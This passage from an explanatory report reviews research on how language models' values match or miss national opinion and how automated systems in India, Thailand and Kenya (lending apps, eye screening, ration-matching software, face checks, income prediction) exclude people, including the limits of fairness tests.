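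The model was often more one-sided than any of these populations. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer. So although the model's answers were closest to those of Americans on average, they were not a good guide to American opinion.

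*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations with data). On some combinations of questions, though, GPT's answers were unlike those of any population.

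The researchers also tested how GPT groups things. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because people use them together. People in WEIRD societies are more likely to pair by category. GPT paired by category about as often as people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used only ten questions to place 107 countries and territories on a map with two axes. One axis runs from "survival" values, such as economic security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance of minorities, and the other runs from traditional to secular values. They placed five OpenAI models on the same map, eventually including GPT-4o from 2024. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

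Other tests have produced exceptions. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's answers to a different questionnaire matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

### What naming a country or changing the language does

Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. With GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71% of countries. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and Taiwan's from 2.40 to 3.94.

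Changing the language of the questions had much less effect. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the answers still resembled American and Canadian opinion more than Russian opinion. This is not very surprising, since a language is a poor guide to a country's values. Arabic, English and Spanish are each spoken in many countries with different values, and many people write to a model in English whatever their first language.

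Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They first measured the gap between each model's answers and local opinion using an English prompt that named no country, then tried four prompts in the local language. The table, calculated from their results, shows how much of that gap each local-language prompt closed. A negative number means the gap grew.

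| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
| "The user is from this country" | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| "Answer as a person from this country" | 9% | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| "Predict how a person from this country would answer" | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, though with that prompt Gemini gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the questions. The models therefore have more information about local opinion than they use when they answer someone from the country. They improved most on religion, gender roles and work, and least on trust in institutions and on democracy.

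No prompt closed much more than a fifth of the gap. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with a country's spread of opinion. If a country splits 60/40, even the best single answer is 40 points away from that split.

Many people ask chatbots for advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or challenge a manager. The prompts covered users from ten countries. Two other AI models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with survey results from the same countries.

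The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the surveys predicted. The difference was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than predicted, apparently because the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese people now report being. Advice about challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than the surveys predicted.

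These sizes are rough because the study compares advice on arranged marriage with people's views on divorce, and assumes that a 3 from an AI judge means the same as a 3 on a rescaled survey. The comparison between languages avoids this problem because the country stays the same. When the user named a country, writing in the local language rather than English made Claude's advice slightly more group-minded and Gemini's slightly more individualist. For GPT-5.4, the difference was not statistically significant. Developers therefore cannot assume that translating a service will move its advice towards local values, or even in a predictable direction.

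### How far to trust the tests

All these comparisons assume that a model's answers reflect something stable about the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with five leading models and 180 survey questions. They reversed the order of the answer options and changed whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. Neither change affects what a question means, but the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

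They also re-examined a well-known claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When GPT-4o had to choose between saving people from different countries, it produced a ranking. When the researchers added the option "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. The ranking therefore depended on the format of the question. This doesn't prove that the model would treat everyone equally in practice, since "no preference" is also the answer a company would want it to give.

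Telling models to answer like someone from a given country also worked badly. Even with the better of two prompting methods, models were almost twice as far from national opinion as countries were from one another. Part of that difference probably comes from comparing a model's individual answers with national averages, which tend to be moderate and therefore close together. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their methods before collecting answers and then look for ways their own results could fail. They do not conclude that such tests are fundamentally invalid.

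Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, took up the challenge by repeating Tao and colleagues' test with 12 models and measuring the noise in each answer:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

If a model's answers to a question vary by 0.5 between runs and 0.7 between wordings, while the models' average answers vary by 1, the ratio of noise to differences between models is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the noise is greater than the differences the test is supposed to detect. This happened for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question, or 42%. Switching from a neutral to a friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map.

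Despite this noise, all ten models that answered enough questions fell on the self-expression side of the map, as in the original study. These results are compatible because the ratio measures how well the test separates models from each other, not how well it separates a model from Jordanian opinion. A distance of 4.10 from Jordan is larger than the biggest shift caused by tone. But the difference between GPT-4o's distances from Finland (0.20 units) and the Netherlands (0.45) is too small to mean much.

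Nguyen and Ahmad are more doubtful of the usual explanation that models lean towards Western values because of their training data. Three Chinese models from the Qwen family, trained heavily on Chinese text, were also on the self-expression side. AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, could not be placed because it refused to answer a question about national pride. However, they asked every question in English, which may have favoured Western answers. Refusals are also a problem because models tend to refuse the questions that divide cultures most. Llama 3.1, for example, did not answer those on homosexuality and abortion.

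Researchers can reduce the noise in survey results by collecting many answers to each question. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) finds that one of its measures needs about 100 answers per question to become stable, and that taking only the model's most likely answer gives misleading results. Asking models to make decisions in realistic situations may also work better than giving them questionnaires. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the instructions changed models' questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average but their decisions by only 2.5%. Research summarised in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) also found that the values a model states correlate only weakly with what it does in such situations.

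Asking more often does not solve the problem of national averages. Natale and colleagues, following the critic Raymond Williams, argue that culture varies between social and economic groups within a nation as well as between nations. They warn against treating AI as if it had no culture and against reducing each culture to a stereotype. Many people also belong to more than one culture, as Mihalcea and colleagues note, so no single national average describes them.

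Durmus and colleagues found a clear example of such a stereotype when they asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It answered "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time when the prompt named no country, and 73.9% of the time when they asked how someone from Russia would answer. The model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Only about 31% of Russians gave that answer, the same share as in the United States, while 42.1% called it acceptable. The model's answers were too liberal before the prompt mentioned Russia, and afterward they were too conservative and even further from Russian opinion.

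### How AI suggestions change people's writing

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) avoided the problems of surveying a model by studying its users. The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online and randomly assigned them to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The suggestions appeared as people typed, up to ten words at a time. The researchers did not tell the model where the writer lived.

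The suggestions cut average writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant. But Indians accepted a larger share of the suggestions (25%, compared with 19%) and gained less speed from each one. They also edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts.

The researchers used software to score the similarity of Indian and American texts on the same topic, with 1 as the maximum. The average score rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The researchers also trained a simple program to guess whether the writer was Indian or American. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unaided texts to 83.5% on aided ones, and for the emails alone from 82.9% to 60%, not far above chance. Since a request for leave seldom mentions food or festivals, the suggestions evidently changed how people wrote as well as what they mentioned. Corrected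 grammar doesn't explain this, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

The evidence that writing moved specifically towards Western styles is weaker. Suggestions also made texts more alike within both the Indian and American groups, as one would expect when everyone uses the same autocomplete. To find the direction, the researchers compared each group's aided texts with the other group's unaided texts. Indian writing moved towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, while American writing moved towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, and they look more certain than they are because the calculation reuses each person's texts in many pairs. Most likely, both groups moved towards GPT-4o's own style, which was closer to American writing to begin with.

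The texts support this. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Most Indian participants ignored these and wrote about what they had in mind. Christmas was the subject of 3 of the 24 Indian texts written without suggestions and 5 of the 36 written with them, a similar share. But descriptions became more generic with suggestions. An unaided text about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while an aided one mentioned "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". An unaided text about biryani, a rice dish, explained how people cook it in Malabar, in southern India, while an aided one praised its "rich flavors and spices".

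GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something clearly Indian, so it had much of the relevant information but did not use it by default. A chatbot user can correct this by mentioning India, but most autocomplete tools give users no way to do so, and the developer would have to supply the country. The study covers only one model from 2024 and English-speaking Indians who take part in online research. These participants are probably more familiar with American culture than most Indians are. The effect on other people could be larger or smaller.

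### Whether a model should match local values

These measurements do not settle how a model should answer. Both Durmus et al. and Wedgwood et al. decline to say that a closer match to local opinion is always better. One survey question is whether "men make better business executives than women do". If most people in a country agreed, a model that matched their opinion would give that answer to a girl asking about careers.

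There is still a good case for following local views. As Tao and colleagues point out, people who write with a model's help may seem more trusting, or more supportive of gender equality, than they are, which can harm them at work. Companies in California also have no obvious authority over how families in Nigeria should balance duty and personal choice. People who take a model's advice live with the consequences in their own communities, and advice that ignores what their relatives expect may be useless.

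But the user may not share the majority view. An Indian woman who asks how to refuse an arranged marriage already has a good idea of what her family thinks, so repeating the majority view would be little help. The Japanese and Russian cases also show that a model's account of local opinion can be outdated or wrong.

A model could instead present several views and let the user choose, an approach researchers call pluralistic alignment. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* summarises a proposal to treat cultural alignment as a two-way process between people and models, so that it doesn't depend only on fixed datasets. Presenting several views suits a long conversation, but an autocomplete tool has room for only one phrase, and software that screens job applications has to produce one decision. It can also be wrong in itself. For example, few people would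 want a model to treat approval of violence against a wife as one reasonable opinion among several.

Human rights are the usual candidate for values that should hold everywhere. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) compared five models' answers with the values of WEIRD countries, and with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. Using both standards is sensible because an answer can be typical of Western countries without being a matter of rights, or the reverse.

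Even agreed principles need interpretation. Durmus and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained partly on principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When asked in Turkish whether a government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests, the model defended free speech as a fundamental right. In the survey, 57% of respondents in Turkey said the government should have that power. International human rights law allows limits on incitement to violence, so the model's answer was a contestable and fairly American reading of those rights.

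The best approach probably depends on the task. A model that helps someone write should follow the writer, and one that predicts public opinion should report how opinion is split, including minority views. Advice is harder. A model can explain what local families tend to expect and what the law allows, and ask what the user wants, without adopting the majority's view. It still needs some limits on what it will recommend, and for now a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, set those limits.

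## How imported systems exclude people, and why fairness tests can miss it

The errors described so far happen inside a model. The model is part of a service that also has a login page, identity checks, a database and perhaps a help desk. People can lose a benefit at any of these points too.

Sunita, an invented applicant, sells vegetables in a small Indian town and wants a loan for a handcart. She would repay it. A lender offers such loans through a phone app designed for salaried city customers. Sunita first has to open the app and produce the right papers. The app then has to match her to her own records, interpret her details correctly and assess whether she is a good risk. If any of this goes wrong, she needs someone who can fix it.

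### From opening the app to appealing

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) describes how such steps fail. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 36 experts: 11 computer scientists, 9 activists, 6 specialists in law and policy, 5 scholars of science and technology, 2 development economists, 2 sociologists and a journalist. All had 10 to 30 years' experience with marginalised communities or social justice, and 24 lived in India. They also studied news reports, policy papers and earlier research on Indian systems since 2009, the year Aadhaar, the country's biometric identity number, began.

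Designers of an app like Sunita's assume that applicants have a smartphone, a data connection and identity papers. At the time of the interviews, about half of Indians had no internet access, and most of them were women, rural people or Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples. Many AI systems worked only in English, which about 10% of Indians understand. Poor people also tend to lack documents.

People already enrolled in a scheme can lose out when access starts to depend on a device. In 2021 India introduced an attendance app for its rural jobs scheme, and workers had to upload two photographs from the worksite each day or lose that day's pay. Rebelo (2025), in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, reports that Chakradhar Buddha, a researcher at LibTech India, asked the government whether it had tested the app before introducing it. It had not, and after his request officials ran a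 trial at a single worksite in Rajasthan.

Matching a person to a record assumes that each phone, name and face belongs to one person and stays the same. Indian women often borrow phones from relatives. If a woman shares a phone with her brother, a lender may assess his calls and messages as hers. Many people own several SIM cards or change numbers often. In door-to-door surveys, men sometimes answer for the women of the household, and the answers go into the database as the women's own.

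Systems that check names or faces can also exclude people. Buddha told Rebelo that many Adivasis have more than one name, spelled in various ways, and that a one-letter difference between a worker's job card and Aadhaar record can delay wages. Uber, the American ride-hailing company, used face recognition that locked Indian drivers out of its app after slight changes in their appearance. Varsha Bansal, a journalist, surveyed drivers in five cities and kept 150 of the 300 responses after cleaning the data. The responses show that drivers lost shifts and income because of lockouts, but not how common lockouts were, since drivers who had trouble were probably more likely to respond.

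Software can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct record if its assumptions are based on other people's habits. One of the experts said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village. Another pointed out that members of the Hijra community, a marginalised intersex or transgender group, may share one house, which a model built around family units can treat as fraud. Rickshaw drivers sometimes cancel a trip in the app and carry the passenger for cash, so the data show no journey. Sunita's customers also pay in cash, so her bank account would show almost no income.

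Some lenders use phone data to judge borrowers because many Indians have no credit history. Popular lending apps associated good credit with calling one's parents daily, storing more than 58 contacts, playing car-racing games and being able to repay within 30 days. Several of the experts thought that the makers of such models had imagined middle-class men as their customers, although many studies of small loans have found that women repay reliably. According to one interviewee's research, women avoided this bias by borrowing in the names of male relatives and repaying the money themselves. The resulting records attribute women's repayments to men, so a model trained on them would underrate women again.

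A right of appeal helps only people who know what went wrong and whom to ask. The experts said automated systems had removed the local officials and front-line workers who used to handle many such problems. One expert described a blind passenger who wanted to pay electronically. The driver insisted on cash and drove off, and the passenger had no way to report it. Even when a company accepted complaints, it sometimes recognised an incident only after an activist contacted its staff directly.

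### How the losses compound

Each of these steps can look acceptable alone. Suppose 80% of the people entitled to a service can reach it, the software matches 95% of those to the right record, it understands 90% of the people it has matched, and it judges 90% of the people it has understood correctly:

share served = 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.62

So 38% go without, although the developer can truthfully report that the model's judgements are 90% accurate. Perfect judgement would raise the share served only to 68%. Keeping the same model but raising the share of people who enter the system from 80% to 90% would bring the share served to 69%.

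Appeals can recover some of these losses. Of every 100 people entitled to the service, about 18 get in but lose out at a later step. If an appeal procedure corrected a third of those cases, the share served would rise to 68%. If people had to appeal through the app, the procedure would not help the 20 who could not open it.

Small differences between groups compound in the same way, as in this invented comparison:

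| Group | Can reach it | Matched | Understood | Judged correctly | Served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried city residents | 95% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 87% |
| Rural informal workers | 65% | 91% | 83% | 85% | 42% |

The gap in who gets the service is 45 percentage points, but a comparison of the model's judgements alone would show a gap of 10.

### What the interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews with experts are a good way to find out how things go wrong, because an experienced lawyer or activist has seen many cases, but they don't reliably show how often. Sambasivan and colleagues usually write that "many" or "several" respondents made a point, without giving a count. They found some of the experts through personal contacts and interviewed all of them in English. Most of the experts described what had happened to other people, and the team did not test the lending apps. The interviews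 also predate chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Some of the examples come from news reports rather than from the experts, including one about a face-recognition service that police used in eight Indian states. Its makers started with a Western model and, to reduce its bias, retrained it on photographs of Bollywood and regional film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, conventionally attractive and able-bodied. The retraining probably helped the software with Indian faces of that kind. But the photographs offered little information about darker-skinned Indians, whom the police are at least as likely to be looking for.

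The researchers treat this as an adaptation that allowed a new bias. This inference is reasonable, but they had no error rates for the software before or after the retraining, so the size of the bias is unknown. The case does show how a system's training data can come to include "Indians" as a group while still failing to represent most Indians. Anyone who tested the retrained software on more film stars would have concluded that the adaptation had worked.

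Besides distorted data, which Sambasivan and colleagues do not consider the main problem, their interviewees accused developers, both Indian and foreign, of applying lower standards to Indian users. In Panchkula and Nagpur, for example, employers gave tracking devices with cameras and microphones to sanitation workers who were Dalits, the people whom the caste system ranks lowest (about 17% of the population). Some women avoided using the toilet for fear that the camera would record them. Indian engineers were mostly men from privileged castes and classes, so hiring locally did not necessarily bring in anyone who had faced discrimination.

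The experts also said that Indian officials were very enthusiastic about AI but that few people were able to check it. The Delhi police's face-recognition software reportedly failed to tell boys from girls. In the United States, public datasets, freedom-of-information laws and an active press had helped bring about bans on police face recognition in some places. The researchers conclude that making a model's outputs fair by Indian standards could be "window dressing" if the people it affects cannot see how it works or challenge it.

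### A fairness test that passes

A fairness test normally compares how a system treats different groups. One common version, *equal opportunity*, takes the people in each group who deserve a favourable decision and compares the share who get one. For a lender, the people who deserve a loan are the applicants who would repay it.

Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people apply for a loan, 800 from dominant castes and 200 Dalits, and half of each group are women. Two lenders each approve 800 of them:

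| Creditworthy applicants | Number | Lender A approves | Lender B approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-caste women | 400 | 340 (85%) | 360 (90%) |
| Dominant-caste men | 400 | 340 (85%) | 320 (80%) |
| Dalit women | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| Dalit men | 100 | 60 (60%) | 80 (80%) |
| All women | 500 | 400 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| All men | 500 | 400 (80%) | 400 (80%) |

Lender A approves 80% of women and 80% of men, so it passes a fairness test for gender. But it approves 85% of dominant-caste applicants and only 60% of equally creditworthy Dalits. A lender that tested only for gender would miss this gap of 25 percentage points, because each caste group contains as many women as men and the gap is the same for both.

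Testing for caste as well reveals the gap, but not always which members of a caste group it affects. Lender B has the same overall approval rates as Lender A for each caste group and each gender. But at Lender B, Dalit men are approved as often as dominant-caste men, while Dalit women are approved half as often. Only a test of caste and gender together would find this.

However, combined tests soon leave too few people in each group for a reliable result. With 100 creditworthy Dalit women, an approval rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If the lender had records for only ten of them, the margin would be about 30 points, and even a large gap could be due to chance. Groups with few examples in the training data, for which the model's error rate is likely to be highest, are therefore also the hardest to test.

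### What such tests presuppose

Running a fairness test requires choosing which groups to compare. Most research has concentrated on race and gender, the divisions that dominate American debate. Sambasivan and colleagues looked at the 138 papers from a leading AI fairness conference in 2019 and 2020. Only a handful mentioned a non-Western country, and only one dealt with such a country in depth. For India, they suggest testing fairness across caste, religion, class, disability, ethnicity, gender, and gender identity and sexual orientation.

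The tester then has to know who belongs to which group. Lenders seldom record caste, so a tester would have to infer it from a *proxy*, a recorded detail that tends to go with it. Surnames can indicate caste or religion in India, but India has no large public list of names like the one from the US census. American researchers often use postcodes, which work because American neighbourhoods have a history of segregation. Postcodes are less informative in India, where many contain both slums and expensive houses. Skin tone is also less informative, because it is less closely linked to social group in India than to race in the United States.

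Software can treat Muslims or Dalits differently even when its data leaves out religion and caste, because of where police install cameras or whose photographs they already hold. When police in Delhi used face recognition to identify protesters in 2020, officials defended it by saying that the software "does not see faith". But without records of religion, any difference in treatment would be harder to measure.

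An equal-opportunity test also requires the right answer for each person. For loans, this means knowing who would have repaid, but lenders have repayment records only for people they approved. If a lender wrongly refused Sunita, she has no repayment record to prove the mistake. A woman who borrowed and repaid in her brother's name is recorded as a reliable male borrower. People who never managed to apply are missing from the data, so a test can find equal treatment among applicants even when half of one group could not open the app.

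Fairness measures grew out of efforts since the late 1960s to turn American anti-discrimination law into statistics, and terms such as "disparate impact" come directly from that law. The measures can still be useful elsewhere, since refusing loans to 40% of creditworthy Dalits would be unfair by almost any standard. But most of them define fairness as treating people alike if they are equally qualified today.

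### Reservations as another idea of fairness

India's constitution also provides for *reservations*, quotas for groups that have long faced discrimination. They began with Dalits and Adivasis and now cover other disadvantaged castes and, under some policies, women, disabled people and religious minorities. The quotas range from 30% to 80%, depending on the policy. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, has banned various kinds of quota. Nearly all the experts Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed brought up reservations as a way to make algorithms fairer.

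The two ideas can conflict. In a simplified example, a college has 100 places, and 5 of the 100 applicants with the highest exam scores are Dalits. Software that admits purely by score gives Dalits 5 places. If "qualified" means having one of the top 100 scores, the software admits every qualified applicant and so passes an equal-opportunity test.

Now suppose a rule guarantees Dalits at least 15 places. Ten more Dalits get in, and ten non-Dalit applicants with higher scores lose their places. The software admits all 5 qualified Dalits but only 85 of the 95 other qualified applicants, or 89%, so obeying the rule makes it fail the test. Supporters of reservations would argue that exam scores partly measure who could afford good schooling, so treating equal scores equally preserves an old injustice. Critics would respond that the ten applicants who lost their places did not cause that injustice.

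Real admissions are more complicated because Indian universities allocate places jointly across hundreds of programmes, using scores, students' ranked preferences and several quotas at once. Economists have studied how to match people to places under such constraints, but Sambasivan and colleagues found that AI fairness researchers had paid the problem little attention. They also cite several studies in which reservations moved resources to disadvantaged groups.

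Reservations suit dividing something scarce, such as university places. They help less with eye tests, where every patient needs a correct result, or food rations, which everyone who qualifies is supposed to get. Equal treatment is not enough for these services either, because a system that wrongly refused food to 10% of the eligible people in every group would still pass an equal-opportunity test.

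### Eye screening in Thailand

The evidence on how services exclude people in practice consists of individual cases, so it does not give an overall failure rate. Researchers and journalists tend to study systems they can access or that people complain about, and nobody has checked a random sample of imported or locally built ones. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* reports that India has deleted 24.9 million ration cards since 2020, but that total does not give a failure rate either, because it includes rightful deletions as well as wrongful ones.

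One of the best-documented cases involves diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. Google had developed a model that detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

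*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11 Thai clinics used Google's model. The researchers visited regularly over eight months to observe and interview nurses. The model rejected more than a fifth of the photographs because Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse unclear ones. That precaution is sensible if a clinic has good lighting and enough time, but these nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, reports image rejection rates of 8% to 39%.

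Under the original rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. This was hard for patients who had no car or could not easily miss work. The software also had to send each picture over the internet. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

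Laboratory accuracy includes none of these losses. If the software rejected a fifth of photographs and detected 90% of the disease in the others, it would find only 72% of cases. The remaining patients would depend on the nurse's judgement or on making the second trip.

The nurses also saw advantages. Many could tell that an eye was abnormal but not how serious the problem was, and some hoped to learn from the software's results. Others wanted support in disagreements with doctors. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that doctors "don't believe us". Another nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and became faster with the tool.

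The team removed one of the main obstacles without altering the model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether a referral was necessary. Okolo (2020) argues in *AI in the "Real World"* that the developers could have avoided the failures by learning how the clinics worked before deployment. That seems right about the lighting and the internet connections, which a visit would have revealed. In the team's favour, they found the problems during a supervised study, before wide release, and published them.

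*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 7,651 patients at nine sites in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same pictures. Both cleared about 95% of the patients who did not have such a case. This is good evidence that an imported model can match or outperform local specialists at reading eye photographs. The trial excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph, so its accuracy figures don't cover them.

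Later results from India are even better. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of patients screened at 45 sites during ordinary use of the software. It detected 97.0% of severe cases and referred the rest to a clinic as moderate cases. These figures exclude about 13% of the sample, because only 3,941 of the 4,537 patients had photographs clear enough to grade.

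Google has since licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand. They aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years, about 1 million of them in Thailand, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. Although the model at first sent many patients on unnecessary journeys, it may eventually reach many people who would otherwise have gone unscreened.

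### A locally built system that cancelled food rations

Locally built systems can also exclude people. In 2016 the Indian state of Telangana began using Samagra Vedika, software from the Indian company Posidex Technologies, to check who qualified for subsidised food. The software combines records from up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. A family that owns a car, for example, loses its entitlement.

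The databases have no common identity number, so the software has to work out which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) describes the general method, called *entity resolution*. The software first cleans the records and sets aside pairs that obviously do not match. It then compares the names, addresses and other details in the remaining pairs and scores how likely each pair is to be the same person. Finally, it groups the pairs that score above a chosen threshold.

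Suppose the records of a poor man and a car owner with a similar name get a similarity score of 82 out of 100. With a threshold of 80, the software treats them as one person, and the poor man's family loses its rice. With a threshold of 90, it treats them as two people, but it may then miss a car owner whose name is written differently in two databases. Amnesty International points out that a state that buys such software to save money has an incentive to catch as many ineligible families as possible, even if more eligible families lose their benefits.

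The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living. The software wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials took four years to decide on her application to renew her ration card, and rejected it in 2021. With help from a charity, she traced the car's real owner. The officials accepted that the match was wrong but refused her again, saying, also incorrectly, that her family earned too much.

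The rules allowed officials to overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but officials often sided with it, so human review gave people little protection. Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The number of wrong decisions is unknown, and the software was not yet in use during the first two years of that period.

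The best evidence comes from a re-check that India's Supreme Court ordered in April 2022. Families sent in 491,899 applications. By July the state had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5%. This rate can't be applied to all the cancelled cards, because only about a quarter of the affected families had applied. Those families may have had stronger cases than the rest, but some eligible families may have moved away or given up.

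Telangana has said that the software attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that the state has corrected most of these errors. The state's figure and the court's can both be true, because they measure different things. Suppose 10,000 families hold cards and 500 of them are ineligible because they own cars. If the software correctly flags 475 of the car owners and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,500 families, it makes 95 mistakes, which is 17% of the 570 cancellations. A large share of cancellations can therefore be wrong even when the error rate among eligible families is low.

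The state also argues that the old system of home visits was opaque and led to corruption. This may well be true, but without error rates for the old system, nobody can say which system excluded more people. Outsiders cannot easily measure the new system's errors either. The state refused to release the source code because Posidex had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year preparing to test a related Posidex product with made-up records, partly to see whether it excluded some groups more than others, but could not afford access. The state was still using the technology to decide on new cards in January 2024, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

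Samagra Vedika matched the records of two different people, while the jobs scheme's payment system failed to match two records of the same person because they differed by one letter. Stricter matching would have protected Bismillah Bee but made things worse for many Adivasi workers. Rebelo reports that in Haryana, another Indian state, people lost their pensions because a family database listed them as dead.

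### Face checks and predicted incomes

Since July 2025, pregnant women and new mothers in India have had to pass a face check to collect food rations from Anganwadi centres, which provide childcare and nutrition. The Ministry of Women and Child Development told Parliament that it had developed the system itself. An app compares each woman's face with her Aadhaar photograph, which may be years old. Pregnancy and illness can also change a face considerably.

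Rizwan (2026), in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, describes a worker who asked a woman to remove her headscarf, wipe away sweat and move towards the light. The facial recognition app accepted her after ten minutes, but it rejected other women. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation, published under the same title (2026), nearly half of those eligible could not get their benefits. In official figures, by contrast, the share of people who had completed the identity check rose from 76.9% in August 2025 (I-CONnect's *Automating Exclusion*) to nearly 98% in June 2026 (South First's *Poshan Tracker*, 2026).

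These numbers do not necessarily conflict, because registering a face once is different from collecting food every time. If a woman had a 95% chance of passing each monthly check, her chance of passing nine in a row would be 63%, assuming failures were random. In practice, the checks probably fail repeatedly for the same women, such as those with the oldest photographs, so fewer women would miss a ration but some would miss several. The ministry did not provide figures for delayed or refused rations, which would settle the question most directly.

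Kenya's new public health insurance shows how a system can misjudge people even when it identifies them correctly. The Social Health Authority has to set premiums for people whose incomes it does not know. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), a model predicts each household's income from answers about its living conditions and possessions, and the premium is a percentage of that prediction. The model's 43 variables include the sex of the head of the household and whether the roof is tile or iron.

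Lighthouse Reports and its partners reconstructed the model from government data and documents. They found that it appears to overcharge more than half of poor households and underestimate the incomes of richer ones, according to iAfrica. For two farmers, it predicted twice the income they earned. In The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026), a health worker said she had seen critically ill people go without treatment because they could not pay the amount the system set.

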